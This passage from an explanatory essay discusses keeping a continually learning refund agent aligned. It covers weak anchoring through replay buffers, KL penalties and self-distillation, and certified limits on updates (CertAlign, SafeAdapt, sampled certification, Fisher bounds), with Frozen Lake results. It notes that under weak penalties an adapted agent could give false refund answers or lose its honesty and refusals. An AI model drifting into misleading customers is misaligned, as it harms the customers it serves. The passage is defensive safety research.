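Updating the weights clearly worked better than filling the prompt with past feedback. But every group came from the same task, so the forgetting score measures only whether the agent retained what it had recently learned. Fallah and colleagues did not test whether it kept its honesty, refusals or other skills.

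The system's safeguards also do little to anchor the agent to a vetted model. The replay buffer holds only recent experience. The two reinforcement-learning methods use a KL coefficient of 0.01, and at that value the optimal policy would give false answers to nearly all of the shop's refund questions. In self-distillation, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the current model at each update, so the original model's share of the teacher falls to 37% after 100 updates and below 1% after 500. The frozen original weights are more useful, because a developer can remove the adapter and return to the vetted model. A shop could add an anchor fairly easily by permanently storing vetted refund conversations and penalizing the adapted model for diverging on them from the model without its adapter.

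### Certified limits on updates

A hard limit holds even when the reward would outweigh a penalty. In the earlier example with a single parameter w, a penalty strength of 9 held w at 1.2. If the new task's loss becomes ten times as large, w moves to 2.05, about halfway to the new task's optimum. A rule that w may never exceed 1.2 gives the same protection however large the reward is and however many updates follow.

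The hard part is finding a limit on updates that guarantees the right behaviour. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, 2026) proposes CertAlign, which confines updates to a region of parameter values where every policy provably keeps the original behaviour. In tests on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, and Lunar Lander, a simple simulated spacecraft, CertAlign was the only method that preserved the original behaviour both in theory and in practice, and the agent could still learn something new.

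The same researchers set out a closely related method in full in *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026).

1. List every state in which some action is unsafe, along with the safe actions there.
2. Find the largest box around the vetted parameters, with a separate interval for each parameter, inside which the safe actions in every listed state provably have a total probability above M/(M + 1). M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state.
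3. After each training step, move any parameter that has left its interval back to the nearest edge.

The threshold guarantees that the most probable action is safe. If a state has M safe actions with a total probability above M/(M + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(M + 1). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/(M + 1). The agent always takes its most probable action, so it takes a safe one.

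On a four-by-four Frozen Lake, the researchers moved the holes, retrained the agent and then tested it on the original grid. All three methods in the table solved the new grid every time. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Dangerous states with a safe choice (%) | Safe journeys on the old grid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining | 88 | 10 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94 | 60 |
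| SafeAdapt | 100 | 100 |

An agent trained with elastic weight consolidation chose unsafe actions in 6% of the dangerous states, which made 40% of its journeys unsafe. On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe but did slightly worse than the other methods on the new task.

The guarantee requires a finite list of states, a label for every unsafe action, and a vetted policy that is already safe. No one can list every conversation a language model might have, and labeling unsafe tokens could miss a lie about a refund, because each token in the lie may be harmless on its own. Language models also usually sample their tokens instead of always taking the most probable one.

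The underlying method can use a sample of inputs instead of a full list. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) certified minimum accuracy on handwritten digits with a small network, and on small photographs with a larger one in which only the final layer kept learning. Their bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers may end up practically frozen. Sampling also adds a margin of error of √(ln 20/(2N)), which is the most by which the true failure rate could exceed the certified rate, with 95% confidence and N independent examples. The margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 refund conversations, and reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million. The result would still be an average over conversations like those in the sample, and that sample might include no recalls.

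*The Geometry of Forgetting*, by Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, treats updates to large models as safe if they keep ½δᵀFδ within a limit, where δ is the change in the parameters and F is the Fisher information for the aligned behaviour. Elastic weight consolidation approximates the same quantity but uses it as a penalty. The limit scales better than interval bounds, but it is accurate only for small changes. For example, in a model with one logit, a limit of 0.1 nats would let honest refund answers fall from 99% to about 53%.

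The shop could simplify part of the problem by having an ordinary program that never learns decide whether a customer is due a refund. That decision depends on a few facts, such as the product, the purchase date and any recall. The agent would only have to report the result. It could still mislead customers when reporting it, so its honesty would still need protection, but developers could check each reply against a known correct answer.
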